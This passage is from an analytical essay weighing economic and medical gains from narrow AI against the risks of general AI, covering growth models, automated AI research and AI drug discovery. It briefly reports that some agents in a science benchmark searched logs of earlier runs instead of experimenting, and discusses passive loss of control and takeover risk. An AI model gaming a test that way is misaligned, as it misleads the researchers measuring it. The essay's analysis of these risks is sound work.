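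At the low end, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) explains that he combines evidence on which tasks AI affects with estimates of how much it cuts their cost. Aghion and Bunel question some of his choices and arrive at 0.7 points. Both estimates are for generative AI over ten years, so they have little bearing on what would happen if machines could do nearly everything.

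### Explosive growth and ordinary gains

Jones and Tonetti, Erdil and Besiroglu, and Bayesian Investor disagree about dates and elasticities, but in all their accounts sustained explosive growth comes when machines can do almost any work a person can. That requires some form of general AI and capable robots. Unless automating research is enough by itself to produce such growth, the growth rates that make refusing AI look ruinous depend on general capability.

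Large but ordinary gains in income do not require automating nearly every task. A 19 percent rise equals about nine years of normal growth, and a 50 percent rise equals about 20 years. Both percentages assume that AI automates all cognitive work, which probably requires general AI, but narrow systems could produce part of the gain. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, making tasks that account for 5 percent of costs infinitely productive adds about 5 percent to output.

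In the earlier example, the cautious society gave up general AI if narrow AI delivered growth of about 2.7 percent a year for ten years, or 31 percent in total. By the formula, narrow systems would have to become perfect at tasks that make up about 24 percent of costs if σ is 0.5, or 47 percent if σ is 0.3. If all the people and resources they freed could move to other work, 13 to 17 percent would be enough. Even that is at least six times the size of the software industry, so narrow AI would have to transform several large industries within a decade.

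Weak links also make it tempting to continue to full automation, because automating the next task raises output more when people do fewer of the tasks. With σ at 0.5, automating the first 5 percent of the economy raises output by 5 percent, while going from 90 to 95 percent doubles it. A society that planned to stop at narrow AI would give up larger gains by stopping the further it got.

### Automating everything with narrow systems

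In principle, every task could be covered by thousands of narrow systems rather than a single general program. One system might read scans, another lay bricks and a third set prices.

For most of its history, automation has relied on specialised tools such as combine harvesters, welding robots and spreadsheets. By Jones and Tonetti's measure, such tools raised the automated share of tasks in American business from a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, but growth didn't accelerate. At the historical pace, the share of tasks done by people would take about 80 more years to fall from 19 to 5 percent, and about 170 years to fall to 1 percent. At the computer industry's pace, those declines would take about 33 and 74 years.

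The last tasks are likely to be the hardest for narrow systems to automate. Many of them are rare or different every time, like finding the fault in an old building's wiring, and few companies would build a dedicated machine for each. A general system can apply what it learned from one task to the next, which is why Bayesian Investor expects automation to depart from its historical pace.

The connections between tasks are another obstacle. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps, in which full automation happens only within an unbroken run of steps that AI carries out. They find that productivity can rise disproportionately as AI improves. A collection of narrow systems would leave many gaps between steps, and any people who filled them would still be weak links. A system that could coordinate the others, notice when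 one had failed and decide what to do instead would itself have to be general.

A patchwork would be safer in some ways. A bricklaying program wouldn't need to know virology and couldn't plan a takeover, and people could shut down one faulty system without stopping the rest. But if the patchwork automated everything, companies could run without people. Growiec and Prettner cite the computer scientists Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell on such a "production web", which could gradually stop serving human needs. They also expect competition to push companies to take people out of decision-making. This would be the passive loss of control that Bengio and colleagues describe, and it could happen without any single system being very capable. Keeping people in charge of the connections between systems would reduce the danger but also slow growth.

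## Whether automating research alone would be enough

Explosive growth may require machines that can do almost any work, but people could get much of what they want from AI without such growth. New medicines, cheaper energy and better materials all come from research, and researchers are a small part of the workforce. If AI that worked only in science could make most of these discoveries, a country could have them without automating its offices, factories and schools.

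The heads of the leading AI companies put research at the center of their hopes for AI. *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, Epoch AI, 2025) collects their statements. Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" lists five ways AI could benefit humanity, and three of them are research in biology, neuroscience and economics. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects AI to cure all diseases and "solve energy". Sam Altman of OpenAI thinks AI may spread through the whole economy as the transistor did, but that its effect on scientific progress will probably "surpass everything else". All three sell general AI for every kind of work, so they are not proposing to restrict it to science. But if they are right about where the benefits come from, that restriction looks attractive.

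Erdil and Barnett disagree. They accept that a technology that automated all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they argue that the same technology would be worth more in ordinary jobs, and that by the time it exists, machines will already be able to do most of those jobs.

### How much growth comes from research

US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9 percent a year between 1988 and 2022. About half of that came from giving workers more equipment. Another 0.8 percentage points was growth in total factor productivity, the part that extra labour and equipment don't explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes only 0.2 points of it to research funded by private firms. Erdil and Barnett add a similar amount for public research, for a total of 0.4 points, or about 20 percent of the growth in output per hour. Better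 management, learning on the job and the spread of known techniques explain much of the rest.

They also compare how strongly output responds to research and to labour in general. Ten percent more labour raises US output by about 6 percent, an elasticity of 0.6. They put the elasticity for research at about a fifth of that, or 0.12. The US also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is far more work to automate outside research.

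These figures may undercount spillovers, because a discovery made in one company also helps its competitors, other industries and other countries, often decades later, and statisticians struggle to trace those gains back to the research. But Erdil and Barnett argue that even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, its elasticity would be only about 0.3, half that of labour.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because the research workforce is so small that a modest number of AI workers could double it. The table applies the elasticities above to two cases. In one, AI workers add the equivalent of 5 percent of the country's labour, and in the other they add 100 percent. (The calculation is the author's own.)

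| AI workers added | Output gain if they work everywhere | Gain if all do research, elasticity 0.12 | Gain if all do research, elasticity 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% of all labour | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 100% of all labour | 52% | 44% | 149% |

While AI workers are scarce, they add more to output in research than in other work, even at the lower elasticity, but the gains from research would take years to arrive. The second row is also much less reliable than the first, because economists estimate elasticities from small changes and because 21 times as many researchers would soon run short of laboratories.

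Companies have little reason to reserve AI for research, even if that would be best for society, because a firm that makes a discovery captures only part of the discovery's value. They will sell AI to whoever pays most, and most of those customers will be outside research. A government that wanted AI used only for research would have to require it by law.

Growth figures also leave out most of the value of curing a disease. Even if Erdil and Barnett are right that broad automation would add more to GDP, automating research could still do more for human welfare.

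### What a researcher's job requires

To find out what automating research would involve, Erdil and Barnett examined 14 tasks that O*NET, a US survey of occupations, lists for medical scientists. They judged that six need only abstract reasoning, meaning work with language, logic, mathematics or code. These six include writing journal articles and applying for grants, but only one of the five most important tasks. The other eight, such as preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials safely, need more than reasoning.

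To do all of a researcher's job, an AI would have to operate computers, work with colleagues, keep long projects on track and handle laboratory equipment. Most ordinary jobs require less. Erdil and Barnett therefore expect AI to automate a large share of the general workforce before it can fully take over research.

The labels are the authors' guesses, and some are debatable. For example, they label teaching laboratory procedures to physicians as needing only reasoning, but planning and directing a study as needing more. Even if planning studies, developing methods, studying health and investigating the causes of disease all counted as reasoning, the total would be 10 of 14, and the other four tasks would still need physical work. The authors also had GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, sort the tasks of 12 research occupations, with similar results, but those labels are guesses too.

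A laboratory could let AI choose the experiments and employ technicians to do the physical work of running them. Some office workers displaced by AI might retrain as technicians. The technicians would be the bottleneck, so research would move more slowly than under full automation, but it could still speed up considerably, and the machines would need to do much less.

AI is also uneven at the reasoning part of science. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) tested this for ARIA, a British research funding agency. It used five virtual worlds with invented natural laws, so that models couldn't rely on what they had read. Each world had about five hidden rules, which the AI had to discover by designing experiments with simulated instruments. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, but neither it nor Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found more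 than three of the five in ecology, physics or genetics. The scoring was lenient, since it used the best of three runs and ignored false claims. Newer models would probably do better, though a real laboratory would be harder.

### Research on AI itself

AI research is likely to be the first field to be fully automated. It needs little physical work, its researchers are expensive, and few rules require a human to do the job. One very good idea can also make up for many bad ones, and AI companies understand the work because they do it themselves.

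AI research is also the field where automation could reinforce itself. AI researchers running on a fixed stock of chips might find better algorithms, which would let the same chips run more AI researchers, and so on. Erdil and Barnett think this loop would be about as likely as not to sustain itself if only researchers' effort mattered. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. If the two are about as hard to substitute for each other as labour and capital are in US manufacturing, where σ is about 0.7, the loop would peter out before AI became ten times as efficient. With the same σ, the weak-link formula implies that if computing power is half the cost of AI research, unlimited free researchers would multiply research output only about fivefold. Nobody has a good estimate of σ for AI research, as Erdil and Barnett acknowledge.

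They also pointed out that decades of better programming tools had not dramatically accelerated research. That was a fair point in 2025, but newer evidence has made it out of date. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI's help.

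The speed-up estimate is rough. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of speed without a matching acceleration in computing power rules out the strongest bottleneck views, on which extra research labour should have made little difference. Davidson still thinks that computing power could become a bottleneck later. This seems right, and it leaves Erdil and Barnett with a weaker but still plausible position, since a twofold speed-up is well within the fivefold limit calculated above. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds,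 a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The data don't yet show whether it compounds. Even if it doesn't, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

If computing power is the bottleneck, choosing experiments well is especially valuable because it gets more out of the same chips. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent did the programming in every run. The study recruited 24 human experts to do the same job under the same limits, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. The experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). This advantage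 has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

Measured by final score alone, models' performance relative to the experts has risen much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave the models well-defined problems with answers that were quick to check. Deciding which problems deserve attention is a different skill, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

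OpenAI's data on its own staff fit this pattern. In October 2026, agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI's September post *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

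AI already does a substantial part of AI research, and it reached that point before it could do most other jobs. This counts against the order of events that Erdil and Barnett predicted, at least for research done on a computer. Their claim about full automation holds up better, because the abilities AI still lacks, such as judgement and persistence over long projects, are useful in almost any profession.

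### Limiting where AI works

A rule that allowed AI only in science would limit where people use a system without limiting what it can do. An AI that could run a drug programme from the first idea to the final trial would have to plan years ahead, write software, obtain resources and direct people. It could use the same abilities to run a company or a hacking campaign. Early runs of the ARIA experiment gave a small example of how little a scientific purpose constrains an agent's methods. Some agents searched the logs of previous attempts instead of discovering the rules by experiment, so Rowstron and Chadha had to isolate each run.

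The rule would also have to specify whether AI research counts as science. If it does, the exemption covers the use of AI that could make it powerful fastest. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) treats this use as a separate source of catastrophic risk. METR judged the risk from Anthropic's July models to be low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the rule excludes AI research, regulators would have to stop companies from using a capable scientific system for the work it may do best.

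Like other controls on use, the restriction would do more to prevent misuse than to prevent loss of control. It would also keep the rest of society from coming to depend on AI.

Suppose that science-only AI raised total growth to 5 percent a year, which is consistent with the few extra percentage points that Erdil and Barnett accept. Both societies in the earlier example would then give up general AI, but only if the science-only system carried a tenth of the risk. If it carried more than half of general AI's risk, the restriction would worsen the trade-off between growth and risk, because it would yield less growth per unit of risk than general AI. A system that helps scientists with well-defined problems might keep the risk to a tenth. A fully automated scientist probably wouldn't, unless misuse and over-reliance made up nearly all of the danger.

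## Medical gains from specialised and general systems

Medical advances would justify a higher risk of extinction than anything else AI-driven research might produce. When Jones counted only faster growth, the highest acceptable risk was 4.9 percent with risk aversion of 2 and 1.9 percent with risk aversion of 3. If the same AI also halves the death rate, from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, those limits rise to 29 and 26.5 percent.

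The ceiling on well-being limits the value of extra income but not the value of extra years of life. Extra years can also be measured in the same units as extinction risk, since both change an individual's chance of dying.

Most of the 29 percent limit comes from longer lives, and the rest comes from faster growth. In the model, halving the death rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent raises the average life from 100 years to 200. Jones discounts the future by 1 percent a year on top of the death rate, so a lifetime counts for 1/(0.01 + 0.01) = 50 years of well-being before the improvement and 1/(0.01 + 0.005) = 67 years after it. Society could accept a one-in-four chance of losing the 67 years and still be as well off as with the 50. If society gives much more weight to future generations, who would also live longer, the limit rises above 90 percent.

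Jones points out a weakness in this reasoning. It treats the death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies. Many people think the chance of extinction is far worse, and they should accept less risk than the model implies.

The model also assumes that growth and cures come from the same AI. Suppose narrow AI halves the death rate at no risk, while the economy keeps growing at 2 percent. General AI would then add only faster growth, and Jones's formula would put the limit on acceptable risk at 4.3 percent instead of 29 (the author's own calculation). Longer lives are therefore a reason to risk general AI only to the extent that the medical gains depend on it.

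### Protein structures

DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best evidence that a narrow system can transform a field of biology. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Determining one protein's shape in a laboratory often took months or years. AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

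DeepMind trained AlphaFold on protein structures that laboratories had already solved. Given a new protein, the program looks up related proteins in other species. If two positions in the chain tend to change together during evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein. The network combines many such clues to predict a three-dimensional structure and estimate how reliable each part is. DeepMind has released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, so a biologist can now look up a structure that might once have taken most of a doctorate to determine.

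AlphaFold 3 extended structure prediction from proteins to DNA, RNA and small molecules. Drug researchers could then map how a candidate medicine might bind to its target, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026). Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures.

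However, turning a protein structure into a medicine takes much more work. Hassabis founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to design drugs with this technology. In July 2025, Fortune (2025) described the company's plan to put its own drugs into human trials. In February 2026, the company announced that its newer system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on a hard test of predicting how molecules fit into proteins. The system also estimates how tightly they bind. When Isomorphic Labs (2026) raised $5 billion in November 2026, it had good preclinical results, but its first drugs had not yet reached the clinic.

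### AI-designed drugs in trials

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, has gone further. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. One of Insilico's programs searched data on diseased tissue, papers and patents for a protein to target, and ranked an enzyme called TNIK highly. Another program designed molecules to block it. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that going from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months, and that the drug then went through a safety trial in 78 healthy people.

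The first results in patients are promising but limited. The trial reported in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) assigned 71 patients at 22 Chinese sites to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) reports that patients on the highest once-daily dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But each group had only about 18 patients, and the trial mainly tested safety. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that patients also stayed on their usual medicines, and mentions rare cases of liver toxicity.

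The Phase III trial should settle whether rentosertib works. It will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients for 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine announced the first dose on September 9, 2026, so complete results can't arrive before late 2027 and will probably take longer.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closest to the market. Its Phase III trials covered nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). AJMC (2025) reported that after 16 weeks, more than half of those who took it had clear or almost clear skin, and about 30 percent had completely clear skin. But whether AI discovered it is debatable, because Nimbus, the company behind the molecule, combined machine learning with physics simulations, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. By the tracker's count, US regulators had not fully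 approved any AI-discovered drug as of October 2026.

AI-based drug discovery has also had failures. Verge Genomics used AI to identify a promising drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug got no further than an early trial. In *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, Bilodeau (2026) reports that AI-discovered drugs do better than others in Phase I, but that this advantage may not last into later phases. Phase I mainly tests safety, while later phases test whether the drug works, which depends on whether its designers have understood the disease.

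Narrow AI systems have clearly made early drug research faster and cheaper, but nobody has yet shown that they produce better medicines. Insilico reaches a drug candidate in 12 to 18 months on average, compared with the usual two and a half to four years, which saves one to three years of a process that can take 15. It makes and tests only 60 to 200 molecules per project.

### General models and agents

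Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that universities and government institutions build most scientific models, while industry dominates general-purpose ones. A government could therefore restrict frontier general models and leave most narrow scientific projects alone. The separation isn't complete, since DeepMind built AlphaFold while pursuing general AI, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, still funds Isomorphic.

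Scientific models also don't need to be enormous. A protein model with 111 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) beat the previous leaders on a standard test, and a genetics model with 200 million parameters beat one with 40 billion. Both results concern size rather than generality, because the larger genetics model was specialised too. Stanford HAI describes a broader physics model that was up to 29 times better than specialised ones, so breadth sometimes helps.

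General systems contribute a different part of the work, such as developing hypotheses and suggesting experiments. Google's AI Co-Scientist does this with several agents that run on Gemini, the company's general model. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticise and rank them, and others refine the best ones. The system has proposed existing drugs that might work against a form of leukaemia, targets for treating liver scarring, and a mechanism by which certain genetic elements spread between bacteria. The drugs and targets held up in laboratory tests, and the mechanism matched a finding that a research team had not yet published. These are real but early-stage scientific contributions, and Stanford HAI still calls the list of experimentally confirmed AI discoveries short.

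General models were unreliable at completing whole analyses. They scored about 17 percent on BixBench, a test of realistic work with biological data. On PaperArena, which tests research tasks based on scientific papers, the best agent scored 39 percent, while experts with PhDs scored 84 percent. These results are weak evidence about the best systems of December 2026, since the BixBench score comes from 2024 models, but newer models also struggled in most of the ARIA experiment's virtual worlds.

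The most productive arrangement now seems to be a general system that calls narrow ones. A language model is good at reading thousands of papers and deciding what to try, but would be a poor substitute for AlphaFold at calculating a protein's shape. Isomorphic combines its simulation models with agents that reason about biological systems. Biomni, an agent from Stanford University and its partners, works across 25 biomedical fields.

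Under this arrangement, the medical gains depend less on general AI than they may seem to. People can also choose the targets and run the narrow programs themselves, as drug designers have done until now, though more slowly. The general system may not need to be very capable either. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from 2024, controls the experiments at ChemAgents, a robotic chemistry laboratory in China. A society could in principle keep general models of about today's ability for such work and refuse stronger ones.

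The best argument for stronger models is that they might help with problems where there is little data. AlphaFold succeeded because biologists had spent decades collecting protein structures in a standard format. Stanford HAI notes that the clearest breakthroughs cluster in fields with this kind of data. There is far less data on how living cells respond to changes, such as a drug blocking an enzyme, and a narrow model can't learn responses that nobody has measured. A general system that reasons well from scattered evidence might still work out why a disease develops, or which experiment would reveal the cause.

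### Trials, data and approval

Drugs have to pass human trials, however capable the AI system that designed them. Phase I takes several months, Phase II up to two years and Phase III one to four years. According to US Food and Drug Administration figures quoted in the tracker, about 70 percent of the drugs in Phase I pass it, compared with 33 percent in Phase II and 25 to 30 percent in Phase III. At these rates, only 6 or 7 percent of the drugs that enter trials pass all three phases.

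Better AI would help more in Phase II than in Phase I. If every drug passed Phase I, the overall success rate would rise only to between 8 and 10 percent, while doubling the Phase II success rate would double the overall rate. To do that, researchers have to choose better targets, which is harder than designing a molecule for a target they already have.

Approval adds more time. Takeda had zasocitinib's main results by December 2025, and the FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). That is about 15 months, even with a priority review. Takeda spent part of that time preparing its application. AI could speed up that work, but regulators would still need to check the evidence.

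Manufacturing could be a serious limit for treatments made from a patient's own cells, because each patient needs a separate batch. It matters less for pills, which factories can make by the million.

Better simulations might eventually replace some experiments. Several groups released "virtual cell" models in 2025, which aim to predict how a cell will react to a drug. Stanford HAI notes that researchers still have to check the models' predictions in the laboratory. Training better models also requires more measurements of living cells, so AI can't remove the experimental bottleneck through reasoning alone.

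All these limits apply to both narrow and general systems, so they reduce the difference between them. If a general system finds a promising molecule in a week and a narrow one takes a year, the general system is 50 times faster. But if trials and approval then take six years, patients get the drug only about 14 percent sooner.

### A century of progress in ten years

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) predicts that "powerful AI" could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into the 5 to 10 years after it arrives. He defines powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields. Millions of copies would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, carry out tasks lasting weeks and direct experiments through laboratory equipment. Such a system would be a fully general agent, so if Amodei's estimate is right and nothing else could produce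 the same gains, the medical benefits and the dangers are closely bundled.

A century of medical progress in ten years means ten times the normal rate. If hospitals ran the same number of trials as today, ten times as many drugs could pass only if the success rate rose to around 60 to 70 percent. That would be extraordinary but not impossible for an AI that understood disease well. Doing it in five years would require a success rate above 100 percent, so hospitals would also have to run more trials.

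Amodei responds that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He argues that when a drug has a large effect, the trial can be smaller and regulators decide faster, as they did with the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19. This is right for some treatments. If a drug halved a death rate of 1 percent a year, then in a four-year trial of 3,000 people, about 60 would die on placebo and 30 on the drug, a gap very unlikely to be due to chance. But a four-year trial can't show whether the benefit lasts for decades or what harm the drug does later.

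The harder limit is that medical advances build on earlier ones. A drug needs about a year of design, at least two years of trials and perhaps a year for approval, so four or five years is fast. Ten years would leave time for about two generations of drugs, and the second could build on what doctors learned from patients in the first. The past century of medicine had many more such rounds. AI could replace some of them, but not all, with laboratory work or simulation.

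AI as capable as Amodei describes might therefore produce about a century of laboratory discoveries in ten years, but a century of improvement in patients' health seems much less likely in that time. Two or three decades' worth seems more reasonable to expect, and would still be the fastest progress in the history of medicine.

### How much of the gain needs general AI

Narrow AI systems can design better molecules for known targets, read scans faster and predict which mutations cause disease, though some of them could also help someone design a pathogen. Understanding diseases with many causes, such as Alzheimer's, is more likely to need general reasoning. The same is probably true of slowing ageing, which matters most for Jones's result because no cure for a single disease would come close to halving the death rate.

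A reasonable guess is that a quarter to a half of the reduction in deaths that AI could achieve over the next 20 years depends on general systems stronger than today's. The evidence is weak, though, and is consistent with anything from a tenth to nine tenths. The share would be near the bottom of that range if clinical trials are the main constraint, and near the top if drugs keep failing because researchers don't understand the diseases.

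The table applies Jones's formula, with risk aversion of 2, to different shares of the medical gain that narrow AI might deliver. In the table, narrow AI delivers its share at no risk and leaves growth at 2 percent, while general AI delivers the whole gain and raises growth to 10 percent. The calculation assumes that both arrive at the same time, so it leaves out the people who would die waiting if one took longer.

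| Share of the medical gain that narrow AI can deliver | Highest acceptable risk if AI halves the death rate | Highest acceptable risk if AI cuts it by a tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 29% | 9.7% |
| Half | 18% | 7.3% |
| Three quarters | 12% | 6.1% |
| All | 4.3% | 4.8% |

In this model, even if narrow systems deliver three quarters of a very large gain, the last quarter is valuable enough to justify a good deal of risk. The acceptable risk depends as much on the size of the gain as on the share narrow systems deliver. Cutting the death rate by a tenth would lengthen the average life from 100 to 111 years, a smaller gain that is closer to what two or three decades of ordinary medical progress might achieve. In that case, the acceptable risk from general AI stays below 10 percent even if narrow AI contributes nothing.

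## Augmenting workers instead of replacing them

Most AI in drug research assists scientists, who still choose the targets and judge the results. Some economists think AI could similarly raise incomes across the economy by helping workers instead of replacing them. If they are right, a country could gain a lot from AI without having machines run its economy.

Automation shifts a task from people to machines, while augmentation makes people more productive at tasks they still do. The difference is clear for a single task but much less clear for a whole job.

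### When a tool does half a job

Suppose a radiologist spends four hours a day reading scans and four hours advising other doctors. The hospital buys a program that reads scans as well as she does. She can now spend all eight hours on advice and handle twice as many patients, although she advises no faster than before. The program automated half of her tasks and augmented her as a worker.

Jones and Tonetti treat computers the same way. In their model, a computer takes over some tasks and never makes people better at the ones they still do by hand. The worker's productivity and wage can rise anyway, because the two kinds of task complement each other.

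When an AI program lets each radiologist read twice as many scans, the effect on radiologists' jobs depends on demand. If cheaper scans bring in twice as many patients, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before. If the number of patients stays the same, it needs half as many, so the program augments some radiologists and eliminates the jobs of others.

For this reason, some economists care less about whether a tool augments workers than about what it does to the value of their skills. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, distinguish five kinds of technology:

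| What the technology does | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speeds up workers' existing tasks | An electric cable stripper in place of a hand tool | May rise or fall, because extra output can lower prices |
| Improves an existing machine | A lighter, faster cable stripper | May rise or fall |
| Automates a task | A robot that installs cables | Falls |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | A clip-on sensor that measures blood oxygen without a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
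| Creates new tasks | Fibre-optic networks, which need skilled installers | Rises |

They consider only the last kind clearly "pro-worker". The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, objects that the paper leaves the term unclear. He has a point, because the effect of most tools depends on prices and demand that nobody knows when the tool is built. That would make it hard to write a law that favours pro-worker tools.

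### The case for steering AI towards augmentation

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made the best-known case for augmentation in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its answers from a human's. Brynjolfsson thinks imitating people is a poor goal for AI. He imagines that the mythical Greek inventor Daedalus had built machines that could do all the work of his time. The Greeks would have had free pottery and plenty of leisure, but no antibiotics or aircraft. Most of the value people have created since then came from doing things that nobody in ancient Greece could do.

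This is a good argument against judging AI by how many existing jobs it can do, but it is less convincing against AI that can also do research, because such AI might have invented the antibiotics itself.

Brynjolfsson also argues that as machines become better substitutes for workers, the workers lose economic and political bargaining power and come to depend on whoever controls the machines. Workers whom an employer can't replace can insist on a share of what they help produce.

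Like Acemoglu and colleagues, Brynjolfsson thinks companies have too much incentive to automate. American employers pay payroll tax on wages but not on software, and the top federal tax rate is 37 percent on wages but 20 percent on long-term capital gains. Firms also have to pay well for scarce skills, so managers may automate to weaken their workers' bargaining position, even if total output falls. AI developers have also built their businesses around selling automation, with AGI as the ultimate goal.

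Acemoglu and colleagues propose taxing spending on workers and their training at the same marginal rate as spending on equipment and software. They would also direct research grants towards AI that works well with people. They think the nearly $3 billion a year that the US government spent on AI research between 2022 and 2024 is enough to make a difference, which seems optimistic given that Isomorphic Labs alone raised $5 billion in one round. Public purchasing would probably have more effect. Government insurance pays for 43 percent of American health care, so the government could favour tools that let nurses take on more of what doctors do.

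Acemoglu and colleagues also argue that augmentation is more practical, because a tool can be useful without being reliable. A robot surgeon has to be nearly flawless, while a doctor can ignore a bad suggestion from an AI tool. But this advantage shrinks as AI makes fewer mistakes, and they assume that AGI is still distant.

### Evidence from people working with AI

The best-known field study of augmentation is *Generative AI at Work* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond. They followed more than 5,000 customer-support agents at a software company that introduced an AI assistant gradually, which let them compare agents who already had it with those who didn't. The assistant suggested replies during text chats, and the agents could use, edit or ignore them.

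Agents who used the assistant resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. The least skilled gained roughly 30 percent, while the best gained little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with six months' experience who worked without it. The assistant had learned from past conversations what the best agents tended to say, and it gave the other agents suggestions based on this.

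If every worker in the economy became 15 percent more productive, the gain would equal about seven years of normal growth, and about half of the 31 percent that the cautious society in the earlier example needed from narrow AI over ten years. The assistant used an early language model, so newer tools could well do more. But a 15 percent gain in one well-defined job is weak evidence about what AI would do for plumbers or judges.

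Experiments on human-AI teams are less encouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time, AI alone 73 percent and the team 90 percent. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 percent, AI 73 percent and the team 69 percent. People who knew more than the AI could tell when to trust it, while people who knew less often overruled it when it was right. Teams did better at creating content than at making decisions, but few of the experiments covered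 creative work. All the experiments date from 2023 or earlier, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks.

### How people use AI now

Anthropic publishes the most detailed data on whether people use AI to augment or to automate. It counts a conversation with Claude, its AI model, as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, and as augmentation if the user learns, checks work or develops something with Claude.

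The balance between augmentation and automation has shifted back and forth. Augmentation made up 57 percent of use in February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). By the September 2025 report, automation led by 49 percent to 47. Augmentation was ahead again in November 2025, at 52 percent (Anthropic, 2026), and PPC Land gives 53 percent for February 2026.

These percentages cover only the chat service. When companies build Claude into their own software, most of the use is automated, and Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) notes that coding is moving from chats to such automated workflows. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares the chat services with Claude Code, a product built for agents. Producing a blog post or article typically took 13 rounds of discussion in chat but a single human instruction in Claude Code.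 The June report gives no overall share for augmentation, but its evidence points to more delegation.

Delegating more work to AI doesn't necessarily mean fewer jobs. Anthropic counts "translate this document" as automation, even if the user is a lawyer who can now take on foreign clients. In a survey of about 9,700 users, those who delegated most were also the most likely to say that AI had made their skills more valuable. But the survey covers only the beliefs of Anthropic's own customers, and people who are already enthusiastic about AI may delegate more.

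Employers describe something between augmentation and replacement. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude reported few layoffs but less hiring. They often got the most value by reorganising jobs around AI. A company that hires less can replace labour without dismissing anyone, so the people who lose out are mostly those it would otherwise have hired.

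### What stopping automation would cost

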